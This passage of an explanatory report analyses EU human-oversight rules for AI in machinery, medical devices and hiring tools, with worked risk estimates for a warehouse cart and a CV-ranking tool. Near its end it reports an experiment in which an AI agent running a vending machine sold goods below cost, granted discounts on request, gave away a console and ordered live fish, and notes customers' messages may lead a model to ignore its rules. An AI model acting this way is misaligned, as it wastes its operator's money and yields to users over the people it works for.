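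After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers might then have only four months with the final text before it applies.

Ståhl and Romani wrote in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (August 2026) that the Commission had launched a proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a draft by early December.

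### The dispute about the transfer

The Parliament and the Council argued that the two laws might overlap and that the machinery sector needed a simpler framework suited to its products. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which could have come under both laws. After the transfer, a manufacturer doesn't, in principle, have to assess the AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Industry received the Omnibus well, according to a government note on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website.

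The saving may be smaller than it sounds. For products in Section A, the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the product's conformity assessment. The Omnibus recitals also describe ways to combine risk and quality management under both laws, and state that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". If that is true of lifts and toys, overlap alone is a weak reason to treat machinery differently. The existing machinery rules provide a better reason for the transfer. Annex III of those rules already covers how to stop, confine and supervise a moving machine, and engineers may find an oversight rule easier to apply if it uses the same concepts.

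Ståhl and Romani argue against the transfer on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In their example, a forklift's AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the transfer temporarily leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules, and that nobody knows how completely the safeguards will carry over. They also point out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

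The paper's claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is too strong, because the Regulation does have rules on learning machines. But those rules might not help much with the paper's forklift example. Because the forklift has a driver, the supervisory function for autonomous machinery doesn't apply. If its vision model stopped learning before sale, it may not count as self-evolving, in which case the duty to record safety decisions doesn't apply either. Annex III to the Machinery Regulation also has nothing like the AI Act's detailed requirements for training data, or its rule that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias.

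Ståhl and Romani also fear that further narrowing the definition of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. Their concern is about future amendments, since the current definition clearly covers a brake intended to prevent collisions.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for machinery would have started on 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A, so the transfer doesn't cause the delay. But if the delegated act is late or weak, a lift with a high-risk AI safety component will have to meet Article 14 after that date, while a forklift with a similar component won't have an equivalent oversight rule.

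### What manufacturers must do from January 2027 to August 2028

The existing requirements in Annex III apply from 20 January 2027, whether or not there are standards for AI in machinery. Several industry associations asked to postpone the rules on independent assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide covered the topic, according to the ETUC, which opposed the request. IBF Solutions, a CE marking consultancy, reports that the industry's updated position paper of March 2026 dropped the request.

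For oversight, the manufacturer of the warehouse cart has to work through these steps:

1. Establish whether the cart's behaviour will evolve in use, and assess the hazards this could foreseeably create.
2. Define the cart's task, movement space and safety limits, and prevent learning or operators from changing them dangerously.
3. Decide whether a supervisory function is relevant. If it is, specify which situations trigger an alert and check that the supervisor has time to respond.
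4. Check that safety doesn't depend on long periods of concentration or on people never making mistakes.
5. Put the remaining risks and any necessary training in the instructions.

The manufacturer doesn't have to provide a human overseer for every AI function. It could conclude that a learning machine sealed inside a housing needs no supervisor during normal operation if nobody can reach its dangerous parts. That conclusion would be much harder to defend under a strict reading of Article 14.

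According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a certified machine must still meet any new AI-related requirements that apply to it.

The Omnibus also lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards. Until AI standards are available under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk AI system that complies with the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to conform to the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This won't help much with oversight in January 2027, because the human oversight standard is still a draft.

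Even when that standard arrives, the scope of the presumption will be uncertain. Annex III doesn't yet have requirements for high-risk AI as a category, so the presumption might cover the existing rules on learning machines, or it might cover almost nothing until the delegated act applies. A cautious manufacturer would treat compliance with the standard as supporting evidence and also show how the machine meets each existing rule. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

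Ordinary machinery standards also leave a gap on AI safety. By April 2026 the Commission had nearly finished reviewing around 670 standards for use under the new Regulation. It planned to cite them with restrictions where necessary, particularly for new or updated requirements such as AI safety. A manufacturer that follows a familiar robot standard may therefore have to show that the AI is safe without relying on that standard.

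The Commission's guide to the Regulation could clarify the open questions, but it won't be binding, and progress has been slow on the parts that matter for oversight. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions, and work on autonomous mobile machinery was on hold until the group finished another topic. The Commission has since released four draft chapters dated 19 October, and its machinery expert group endorsed them on 5 November. According to IBF Solutions, the notes on autonomous mobile machines were still not final. Manufacturers may have to decide for themselves when a supervisory function is "relevant".

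Models that will still be on sale in August 2028 need more planning. Under the AI Act, a provider can keep selling an unchanged type of high-risk system if it lawfully sold the first unit before the duties began. The Omnibus doesn't add a similar grace period to the Machinery Regulation, though the delegated act might. For a cart with a long sales life, it may be cheaper to include an override and a stop function now, in a form that could satisfy Article 14, than to redesign the controls in 2028.

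### Medical devices and mistakes by users

The Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, has no equivalent of the supervisory function. It requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and the manufacturer must reduce those risks as far as possible without worsening that balance. Human oversight can affect the balance. An automated insulin pump, for example, adjusts the dose while the patient sleeps. If the patient had to approve each change, dangerous blood sugar levels could go untreated all night. Dose limits and an alarm would probably protect the patient better.

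The Regulation deals with human mistakes mainly through a rule on use error in Annex I. The manufacturer must reduce, as far as possible, the risks that arise from the device's ergonomic features and the environment in which people will use it. It must also consider the users' knowledge, experience, education and training and, where applicable, their medical and physical condition. The manufacturer must include use error in the risk assessment, which determines the measures required.

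Suppose a program marks suspected bleeding on brain scans. If only experienced neuroradiologists will use it, the manufacturer can reasonably expect them to recognise many of the false marks. If junior doctors will also use it at night, the program may need a clearer display of uncertainty or a rule that sends certain scans to a specialist. The manufacturer can require training only after it has reduced the risk as far as it can through design and protective measures.

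Additional rules apply to devices intended for lay people. The manufacturer must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that lay users handle the device wrongly or misinterpret its results. Where appropriate, these users must be able to check that the device will work as intended and, if applicable, get a warning when it has failed to give a valid result. Devices that monitor a patient's clinical parameters need alarms for situations that could lead to death or a severe deterioration in health.

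### Combining the medical device rules with Article 14

Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs assessment by a notified body, so AI software of this kind will generally be high-risk under the AI Act. Its manufacturer will have to comply with both the AI Act and EU medical device law from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission first limits some of the Act's requirements.

Work on use error will cover part of Article 14, particularly whether users understand the device and interpret its output correctly. Automation bias needs separate attention, because a radiologist can use the brain scan program exactly as instructed and still accept a wrong "no bleeding" result because the program has been right for months. User tests should therefore check whether users catch convincing but wrong outputs, as well as whether the screens and buttons confuse them. The manufacturer also has to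 consider whether the radiologist can disregard or reverse the result before it affects treatment.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer's instructions must state any special training or qualifications that users need. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require the hospital itself to choose a suitable overseer for its scan-reading software, but the warehouse won't have this duty for its cart.

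In June 2025 the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group published joint guidance stating that the two laws complement each other and apply at the same time. Under this guidance, a manufacturer may include the AI Act's documentation in the documentation it already keeps for the device. The European Parliament and Council take a similar approach in the Omnibus, which requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining risk and quality management under both laws.

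A manufacturer could therefore keep one risk file for the brain scan program. It could list "radiologist accepts a missed bleed" as a hazardous situation, followed by the design measures, the training and the results of user tests. The same evidence could serve both laws, but the manufacturer would still have to check it against each law's requirements. For example, showing that the benefits outweigh the risks for patients overall doesn't show that the radiologist can override a particular result.

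In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, as part of a wider revision of the device rules. The Omnibus adopted in July 2026 moved only machinery, and its recitals still list the medical device regulations among the Section A laws. The medical device proposal doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it does become law, Article 14 will no longer apply directly to AI in medical devices, and hospitals will lose their specific duty under Article 26 for these devices unless the revised device rules replace it.

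## Estimating the risk and ranking the possible measures

Manufacturers choose oversight measures in a loop. They estimate a risk, apply a measure if the risk is too high, and estimate the risk again. Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires this loop for machinery. The international standards ISO 12100, for machinery, and ISO 14971, for medical devices, describe it in more detail. The draft standard prEN 18228 adapts it to AI systems.

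### One pass through the loop

For the self-driving warehouse cart, which engineers would call a driverless truck, one pass could look like this:

1. The manufacturer sets the limits of use. The cart moves pallets at up to 2 metres per second in aisles where people also pick goods by hand. Foreseeable misuse, such as riding on the cart, belongs in this description.
2. It identifies hazards and traces how each could lead to harm. A heavy moving cart is a hazard. Someone kneeling in the aisle to read a label creates a hazardous situation, and the harm is a crushed leg.
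3. It estimates the risk from the severity of the injury and its probability. Under ISO 12100, the probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is and whether they can avoid or limit the harm.
4. It compares the estimate with its acceptance criteria.
5. If the risk is too high, it applies a measure, such as a scanner that stops the cart when a person is near.
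6. It estimates again with the scanner in place and looks for new hazards. A cart that brakes hard may throw its load onto someone, so the manufacturer may also have to lower the speed or secure the pallet.

The manufacturer repeats the last steps until each remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO 14971, if a risk is still too high and no further measure is practicable, the manufacturer of a medical device may weigh that risk against the medical benefit. Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't mention such a comparison.

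Risk assessment continues after the system is sold. Article 9, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life, and providers must include what they learn from monitoring it in use. If warehouses report near misses at one type of junction, the manufacturer has to return to step 2.

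Article 9(3) also limits the risks that the provider of an AI system must consider to those it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking tool must consider the risk that the tool learns to rank younger applicants higher, but not an employer's own decision to hire nobody over 50.

### Who decides what is acceptable

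A risk estimate is of little use until the manufacturer has decided how much risk it will accept. ISO 14971 and the draft standard prEN 18228 both leave that decision to the manufacturer. In its introduction to the draft, CEN-CENELEC adds that providers take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when they judge whether a system is suitable for the market. A provider would therefore struggle to defend a risk well above that of comparable products, whatever its own criteria.

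The draft's table of contents lists separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires both to be acceptable, and the overall risk can be unacceptable even when each individual risk is acceptable. Suppose a cart has 20 separate hazards, and each causes one serious injury per 1,000 cart-years. Each hazard might look acceptable on its own, but together they cause one serious injury every 50 cart-years, or two a year in a fleet of 100 carts.

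Under Article 9(8), providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. A provider that first measures how often its system misses people, and then declares that rate acceptable, has not complied. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so an authority that disagrees with a provider's choice has to argue that the thresholds are inappropriate for the system's intended purpose.

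Only the introduction, scope, contents list and some of the definitions of prEN 18228 are free to read. The German and English edition costs from €173.40. In June 2026 the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft listed 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, which now looks early. The draft incorporates some or all of the human oversight standard, which it cites under its old title, into its own requirements. A provider that wants to follow the risk standard will therefore probably need both standards.

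### The dispute over "tolerable risk" in ISO 12100

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still current. The first draft of its revision failed the vote at CEN, and the second failed at both ISO and CEN, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), which sets out the French position. The German comment period for a third draft, which DIN lists as *Safety of machinery* (2026), closed on 14 September 2026, and the ISO vote closed a day later. No result appears to be public as of early December.

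Because of the delay, the Machinery Regulation could start to apply in January 2027 without a general standard on risk assessment that gives a presumption of conformity. Certifico, an Italian compliance publisher, points out that the 2010 edition is not harmonised under the Regulation and doesn't cover all of its requirements. Manufacturers can still use the 2010 method, but they have to check its results against the text of the law.

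One disputed point affects how much a manufacturer may rely on a human overseer. The drafts define "tolerable risk" as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and at least in line with legal requirements. France accepts the reference to the law but objects to a flow chart that seems to let a manufacturer skip the order of measures altogether if it finds a risk tolerable. France fears that manufacturers will accept risks they could have reduced.

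A cart manufacturer could use that shortcut by arguing that a supervisor at a screen already makes the risk tolerable, so the cart doesn't need a scanner. This argument fails under the Machinery Regulation, which requires the manufacturer to eliminate the hazard or minimise the risk through design before considering anything else. France wanted the flow chart removed or linked to residual risk, and said it would vote against the next draft if nothing changed. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, the third draft left the chart unchanged but resolved France's other objection, about guards for moving transmission parts.

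The third draft also covers AI, but only briefly. It adds restrictions on the use of AI to the limits a manufacturer should consider, and "unintended self-developing behaviour" to the operating states in which the manufacturer should look for hazards. For details, it refers to a separate technical report on machine learning in machinery.

### Scoring the warehouse cart

For the parts of a control system that perform safety functions, engineers often use ISO 13849-1. Its risk graph turns three judgements into a required performance level from a to e, which determines how reliable the safety function must be. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, gives the choices:

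- The injury is slight (normally reversible) or serious (normally irreversible, or death).
- Exposure is seldom or short, or it is frequent or long.
- Avoiding the hazard or limiting the harm is possible under specific conditions, or scarcely possible.

Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from working when someone needs it.

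| Level | Judgements that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst case within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidance possible | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | About one in 10,000 hours |
| b | Slight injury, with either frequent exposure or avoidance scarcely possible | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | About one in 100,000 hours |
| c | Slight injury, frequent exposure, avoidance scarcely possible; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidance possible | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | About one in 330,000 hours |
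| d | Serious injury, with either frequent exposure or avoidance scarcely possible | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | About one in 1 million hours |
| e | Serious injury, frequent exposure, avoidance scarcely possible | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | About one in 10 million hours |

The manufacturer scores the cart as if it had no safety function, because the score determines how reliable that function must be. A loaded cart can crush a leg, so the injury is serious. Pickers work in the same aisles all day, so exposure is frequent. The cart is quiet, and a picker may be kneeling when it comes round the end of the shelving, so avoidance is scarcely possible. Together, these ratings give level e. If the aisles were wide and the cart slow and loud enough for people to step aside, the result would be level d.

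Even a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours can mean several failures a year across a fleet. If 1,000 carts each run 4,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 4 million hours. The manufacturer should then expect about four dangerous failures a year at the upper limit of level d, and one every two and a half years at the upper limit of level e. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at that moment.

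The specification of the safety function then includes this level. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German accident insurers, the specification must also state the event that triggers the function and the reaction that brings about the safe state. For the cart, the function could be a full stop at level e, triggered when a person is inside the scanner's field. The design of that function includes the cart's stopping distance.

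These failure rates cover faults in the control system, such as a broken relay or a frozen processor, but not cases where a camera works properly and the system still fails to recognise a worker in dark clothing. A manufacturer that uses a vision model to detect people has to establish separately how often the model misses someone, even if the hardware meets level e.

### Why the overseer stays out of the first estimate

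"Avoidance" in the risk graph mainly concerns the person in danger, so the manufacturer has to judge whether the picker can notice the cart, understand what is about to happen and get out of the way. The manufacturer might mistakenly answer "possible" because a supervisor is watching on a screen and can press stop.

That answer would lower the required level from e to d, allowing ten times as many dangerous failures. To make up the difference, the supervisor would have to catch at least nine in ten of these failures in time. The risk graph doesn't include this success rate, so the manufacturer would be relying on a figure it had neither stated nor tested. Whether a supervisor could react quickly enough depends on the time available, and people's actual error rates need separate evidence.

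Assuming an attentive supervisor in the first estimate would also hide the need for a technical measure, because the cart would look safer than it is and a better scanner would look unnecessary. The manufacturer may then count the supervisor a second time, as a protective measure. If the warehouse later gives the supervisor three more carts to watch, nobody reading the risk file would see that the required level had depended on undivided attention.

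The manufacturer avoids this by first scoring the cart's risk as if no supervisor were present. It can still add a supervisor afterwards and estimate the effect, and the file will then show how much of the protection comes from the cart and how much depends on the warehouse.

### The order of measures in the three laws

The three laws use much the same list of measures, but they don't introduce it in the same way.

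| | AI Act, Article 9(5) | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.2(b) | Medical Device Regulation, Annex I, section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the order explicit? | No: the provider must ensure all of the following | Yes: "in the order given" | Yes: "in the following order of priority" |
| Design | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development | Eliminate hazards or, if that isn't possible, minimise risks through inherently safe design and construction | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture |
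| Protection | Where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that can't be eliminated | Necessary protective measures for risks that can't be eliminated | Where appropriate, protection measures, including alarms if necessary, for risks that can't be eliminated |
| Information | The information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training for deployers | Information on residual risks, any special training and any protective equipment | Safety information and, where appropriate, training for users |

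The AI Act never mentions an order for the measures, but Article 9(5) requires design measures as far as technically feasible and reserves control measures for risks that the provider can't eliminate. A provider that follows both rules arrives at the usual order. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, therefore probably goes too far in concluding that Article 9 doesn't rank the measures at all and that the new standard supplies the ranking.

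The difference could still matter in a dispute. Under the Machinery Regulation, an authority only has to show that the manufacturer chose a warning where a guard was possible, whereas under the AI Act it has to show that a design measure was technically feasible and that the provider failed to take it. But the draft risk management standard has a section on a "hierarchy of risk control", so a provider that wants the presumption of conformity will have to follow an explicit order anyway.

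The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation also require the residual risk to be acceptable. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to evaluate risks to determine whether it must reduce them further "in accordance with the objective of this Regulation", but does not refer to acceptable risk. This is one reason the French objection to a "tolerable risk" shortcut has weight.

### Where human oversight belongs in the order

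None of the three lists mentions human oversight. Its place depends on what the manufacturer actually supplies.

A stop command built into the cart's control system is a protective or control measure. The manufacturer can test whether the command arrives, how quickly the cart reacts and what happens if the connection fails. An alarm that calls the supervisor belongs at the same step, where the Medical Device Regulation explicitly mentions alarms. Both measures still depend on a person, so ISO 12100 treats emergency stops as complementary to other protection. The current draft defines such complementary measures.

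An instruction in the manual to "supervise the cart at all times" is information, the weakest kind of measure. It does not change the cart, and it works only if somebody reads it, assigns a person and keeps that person at the screen. For medical devices, the European annexes to the 2012 edition of ISO 14971, which later editions replaced, did not let manufacturers count information given to users as reducing risk.

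Many oversight arrangements combine a technical control with human judgement. If a diagnostic program can't release a report until a doctor confirms it, the lock is a control measure that the manufacturer can test. The doctor's judgement is not part of the product, though the manufacturer can improve it with a clear display and training. The manufacturer should estimate the effects of the lock and the judgement separately, because even a lock that never fails won't stop incorrect reports if the doctor confirms every report.

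VDE classes human oversight as an "external" risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system. Verification is the harder of the two because it requires evidence that the measure works, which a job description at the customer's site doesn't provide. Article 9(5) also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the context in which it will probably use the system. For example, a provider that knows its customers are small warehouses with one person on the night shift can't assume a trained control room team when it estimates the risk.

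The draft human oversight standard appears to treat measures that depend on the deployer with similar caution. Its contents list, published by DIN, has separate sections on alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and a section headed "Limitations on residual risk" under measures that the deployer implements. That heading suggests that the draft limits how much risk a provider may leave to deployers, but the contents list doesn't show how strictly.

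### What "technically feasible" does to the order

The words "technically feasible" in Article 9(5) decide how soon a provider may turn from design to a human overseer.

Read literally, they do not let the provider take cost into account. If a €2,000 scanner would stop the cart reliably, the provider has to fit it, even if a supervisor who already works in the building would cost nothing extra. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the Act less strictly and argues that Article 9(5) reflects the British-style safety principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a manufacturer may stop reducing a risk when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

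Teichmann's reading has some support in the text. Article 9(3) covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce, and Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance between measures. But those words concern which risks count and how the measures fit together, whereas the rule on design in Article 9(5) mentions only technical feasibility. In a similar argument about medical devices, the same 2012 annexes to ISO 14971 took the strict view that "as far as possible" in EU law left no room for economic considerations. A cautious provider would use cost to choose between equally effective design measures, not to justify replacing one with a supervisor.

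Article 8 of the AI Act limits what counts as feasible by requiring providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. CEN-CENELEC define this as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research. A provider therefore probably doesn't have to build in a technique that has only worked in a laboratory. This changes as the technique matures, so the provider has to reconsider it at its regular reviews. For example, an override may be the best available protection in 2026 but no longer be an acceptable substitute for a design measure in 2030.

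The phrase also leaves unclear where design ends. Even if a provider shows that it can't make its vision model any more accurate, human monitoring may not be the only measure left, because a simple laser scanner that detects any solid object could stop the cart without the model. But Article 9(5) refers to the design of "the high-risk AI system", and the scanner may be part of the cart rather than the AI. For a complete product, the better view is that the manufacturer must consider the scanner, because the person in the aisle is exposed to the risks of the whole cart. If the software is sold separately, its provider may have to make the scanner a condition of use in the instructions.

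Feasibility also matters for human oversight, because under Article 14(3) providers build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". A provider that could build in a stop command but only tells customers to unplug the machine should therefore expect to have to explain why.

### How far assessors can differ on the same product

The risk graph looks precise, but its inputs are judgements. Three competent assessors could score the same cart in the same warehouse as follows.

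| Assessor's view | Injury | Exposure | Avoidance | Level | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickers share the aisles all day and often kneel | Serious | Frequent | Scarcely possible | e | 0.4 |
| Pickers share the aisles, but can step aside | Serious | Frequent | Possible | d | 4 |
| Pickers cross the cart's route a few times a shift, and can step aside | Serious | Rare | Possible | c | 12 |

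The last column uses the fleet of 1,000 carts described earlier. The most permissive assessor would allow 30 times as many dangerous failures as the strictest, although all three agree on the injury. Disagreement about the injury would have a larger effect than disagreement about exposure or avoidance alone. In the first row, changing only "serious" to "slight" lowers the level from e to c, while changing only one of the other two judgements lowers it to d.

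This arithmetic shows how far results can spread, but not how often real assessors differ by that much. Part of the spread comes from the wording, since "seldom" and "frequent" have no natural boundary and "possible under specific conditions" depends on which conditions the assessor has in mind. Other differences arise because assessors assume different limits of use. The third assessor may be thinking of a warehouse where pickers have their own aisles, and would then disagree with the others about the intended purpose rather than the risk.

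A manufacturer can reduce these differences cheaply. It can count how often people enter the cart's path in an ordinary week, and test whether kneeling volunteers notice a dummy cart in time. It can also ask several people to score the cart separately before they discuss it, and record the reasons for each score. Where a standard for the specific type of machine already sets the level, the manufacturer can often use that level without debating it. If the assessors still disagree, choosing the higher level costs money, but the result doesn't depend on who took part in the assessment.

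The difference between c and e can decide which oversight measures are chosen. An assessor who arrives at c may conclude that a modest scanner and a supervisor are enough, while one who arrives at e needs a highly reliable stop function, after which a supervisor may add little.

### When the harm is discrimination

The method was developed for products that injure people, and it is least convincing where the harm is unfair treatment. Suppose 40,000 people a year apply for jobs through a CV-ranking tool, and tests suggest that it wrongly keeps 200 of them off the lists that recruiters read. The average applicant has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongful exclusion. But if all 200 are among the 4,000 applicants over 55, those applicants face a 5 per cent chance and everyone else faces none. That looks like age discrimination, yet probability times severity gives the same total as it would for a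 tool that was merely inaccurate and made 200 errors at random.

Severity is just as hard to score. A missed interview may do little harm to one applicant but serious harm to another who has been out of work for two years and applies to ten employers that all use the same tool. In the machinery graph, a harm counts as slight if it is normally reversible. That test may not suit harms to rights. When the Commission considers adding uses to the high-risk list, Article 7 of the AI Act doesn't allow it to treat outcomes that adversely affect fundamental rights as easily reversible. The rule binds the Commission, not the provider, but a provider that scores discrimination as "slight, because the applicant can apply elsewhere" would have difficulty defending that score.

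Avoidance is easier to judge, since applicants usually don't know how the tool ranked them and so can't protect themselves. Performance levels don't help here, because a biased ranking tool may discriminate steadily while every part of it works as designed, unlike a faulty stop function, which fails at a particular moment.

The deeper objection is that people hold rights individually, so a low average risk can't justify violating one person's rights. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes acceptable residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights", although it aims to explain the Act on its own terms. The post also points out that only a narrow group of deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights before use. Private employers that use a CV tool generally aren't in that group, so the provider's assessment may be the only one. Teichmann asks how much bias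 or intrusion into privacy is acceptable, notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds, and argues that the answer requires political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

The objection is right about justification, but providers still need to measure discrimination. Without an estimate, a provider couldn't tell which of two versions of the tool discriminates less, or whether a correction worked. Article 9(8) also requires thresholds for testing. Such a threshold is best used to trigger action. For example, if the share of older applicants in the top ten is more than two percentage points below their share among equally qualified applicants, the provider investigates and doesn't release the version. Staying within the two points doesn't make the remaining difference lawful.

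The drafters of the standards have partly accepted the criticism. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard reproduces definitions from the working draft of prEN 18228, which may have changed since. In those definitions, CEN count interference with fundamental rights as harm in itself, whether or not it leads to injury or financial loss. A note states that severity need not be a number. For fundamental rights, it depends on the following:

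- the nature and strength of the harm
- its significance and scale, including how many people or groups it affects
- whether anyone can remedy it
- whether it affects children or others at disproportionate risk

This helps with the 200 applicants, because a provider has to consider who they are as well as how many there are. The risk management draft also explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

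Annex C of prEN 18228 deals directly with fundamental rights. Its headings, as listed by CEN-CENELEC, cover who has a legal duty to respect a right, the scope, strength and character of the right's protection, how to assess the extent of an interference, and the criteria for accepting one. These topics are closer to the questions a court asks than to the inputs of a risk graph. EU law already makes such distinctions: nothing can justify torture, but the law may limit privacy if the limit is proportionate and serves a legitimate aim. Such an approach would let a provider rule out some outcomes and weigh the risks of the rest. The annex is only informative, so a provider could follow the standard without adopting it.

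For a CV tool, discrimination law makes the approach more concrete. A criterion that looks neutral, such as penalising gaps in employment, can still disadvantage women who took time off to raise children. The employer then has to show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A provider that first asks whether the criterion is justified may find that it should remove it, and then doesn't have to estimate how often the criterion does harm.

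CEN's draft also recommends that providers consult the people affected, or organisations that represent them, from the earliest stage of a project, on topics including the acceptance criteria. The consultation can lead the provider to change the intended purpose or add design measures. It would address part of Teichmann's concern, since the company that profits from the tool would no longer decide alone what others have to put up with. Consultation is again a recommendation, though, and the provider may still disagree with what it hears.

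The order of measures works better for the CV tool than the scoring does. Removing the penalty for employment gaps is a design measure. A check that blocks a ranking when one group's results fall below a set threshold is a control measure, and so is a button that lets the recruiter change the ranking. But if 200 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top ten files, the button doesn't help the other 190, including anyone the tool has wrongly ranked low. The provider could have the tool add five randomly chosen files from further down the list, so that the recruiter might notice a pattern. An instruction to "watch for bias" would come last, and the recruiter would be looking for bias only among applicants the tool already favours.

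## Designing a product that stays safe without human intervention

EU law puts design changes ahead of supervision, so a manufacturer must work out what design can achieve before deciding what a person should do. The manufacturer can limit what the system can do, keep people away from the hazard, add an independent function that overrides a learned controller, or make the system move to a safe state when something goes wrong. Most products need more than one of these measures.

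### Limiting speed and force

A machine that is too slow or too weak to injure anyone needs little supervision. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a 400-kilogram warehouse cart carries 800 joules at 2 metres per second but only 50 joules at 0.5.

For robot arms that work beside people, the current industrial robot standard, ISO 10218:2025, turns this idea into measurable limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition, which listed four ways for people and robots to share a workspace but gave no details on how to implement them. The new edition limits force and pressure for different parts of the body, and it treats a hand trapped between the gripper and the table differently from a bump that leaves the arm free to recoil. The integrator, the company that builds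 the robot into a workplace, must measure the forces and pressures that occur on contact.

Force and pressure both matter because the same push can be harmless or painful depending on the contact area. A force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. On an edge with a contact area of 1 square centimetre, the pressure is ten times as high. Rounded edges and soft surfaces can therefore protect people without slowing the robot down.

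The measurements hold only for the set-up that the integrator tested. If the factory replaces a padded gripper with one that carries sheet metal, the old results don't cover the risk of cuts. The instructions must therefore state the masses, contact areas and limits. Someone could also change a limit that exists only in software, so the standard requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes. Limiting speed also slows the work. At the standard's "reduced speed" of at most 250 millimetres per second, an arm needs at least four seconds to move one metre.

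The part of the standard written for robot manufacturers excludes applications involving mobile platforms, so the cart's manufacturer can use its reasoning but has to justify its own limits.

### Limits on what a software agent can do

An AI agent can cause harm by spending money, deleting files or sending messages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version had better models and tools, and a second AI agent acted as "CEO". Results improved in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

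Automatic limits would have prevented this without anyone having to approve every sale. Payment software that rejects any price below cost would have stopped the cheap cubes and the free console, and a list of permitted products would have stopped the fish. Such limits have to be outside the model, so that they apply whatever the model writes. An instruction telling the model never to sell at a loss is weaker, because the model may misapply it or a customer's messages may lead the model to ignore it.

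An office purchasing agent could have the following limits:

| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted actions | The agent can place orders but can't change supplier accounts | A permitted action does harm, such as an order for 1,000 printers |
| Read-only access | It reads stock levels and suggests orders | Staff act on a wrong suggestion, or the agent reveals confidential data |
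| Spending limit | €200 per order | It places 50 orders in a day and spends €10,000, unless there is also a daily limit |
| Delayed execution | Orders go out after 24 hours | Nobody checks the queue, so the delay only postpones the harm |
| Reversible actions | Deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days | Someone notices the loss on day 31 |

Reversibility is the hardest of these to judge in advance. The company can cancel an order, for example, but it can't undo the leak of a price list to a competitor. A provider could let the agent carry out reversible actions by itself and reserve the rest for a person.

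The limits cap the harm an agent can do, but none of them ensures that a permitted action is sensible. An agent with a budget of €200 a day can still buy the wrong stationery every day for a year. Capping the harm may be enough when the agent buys stationery, but not when it buys medicines.

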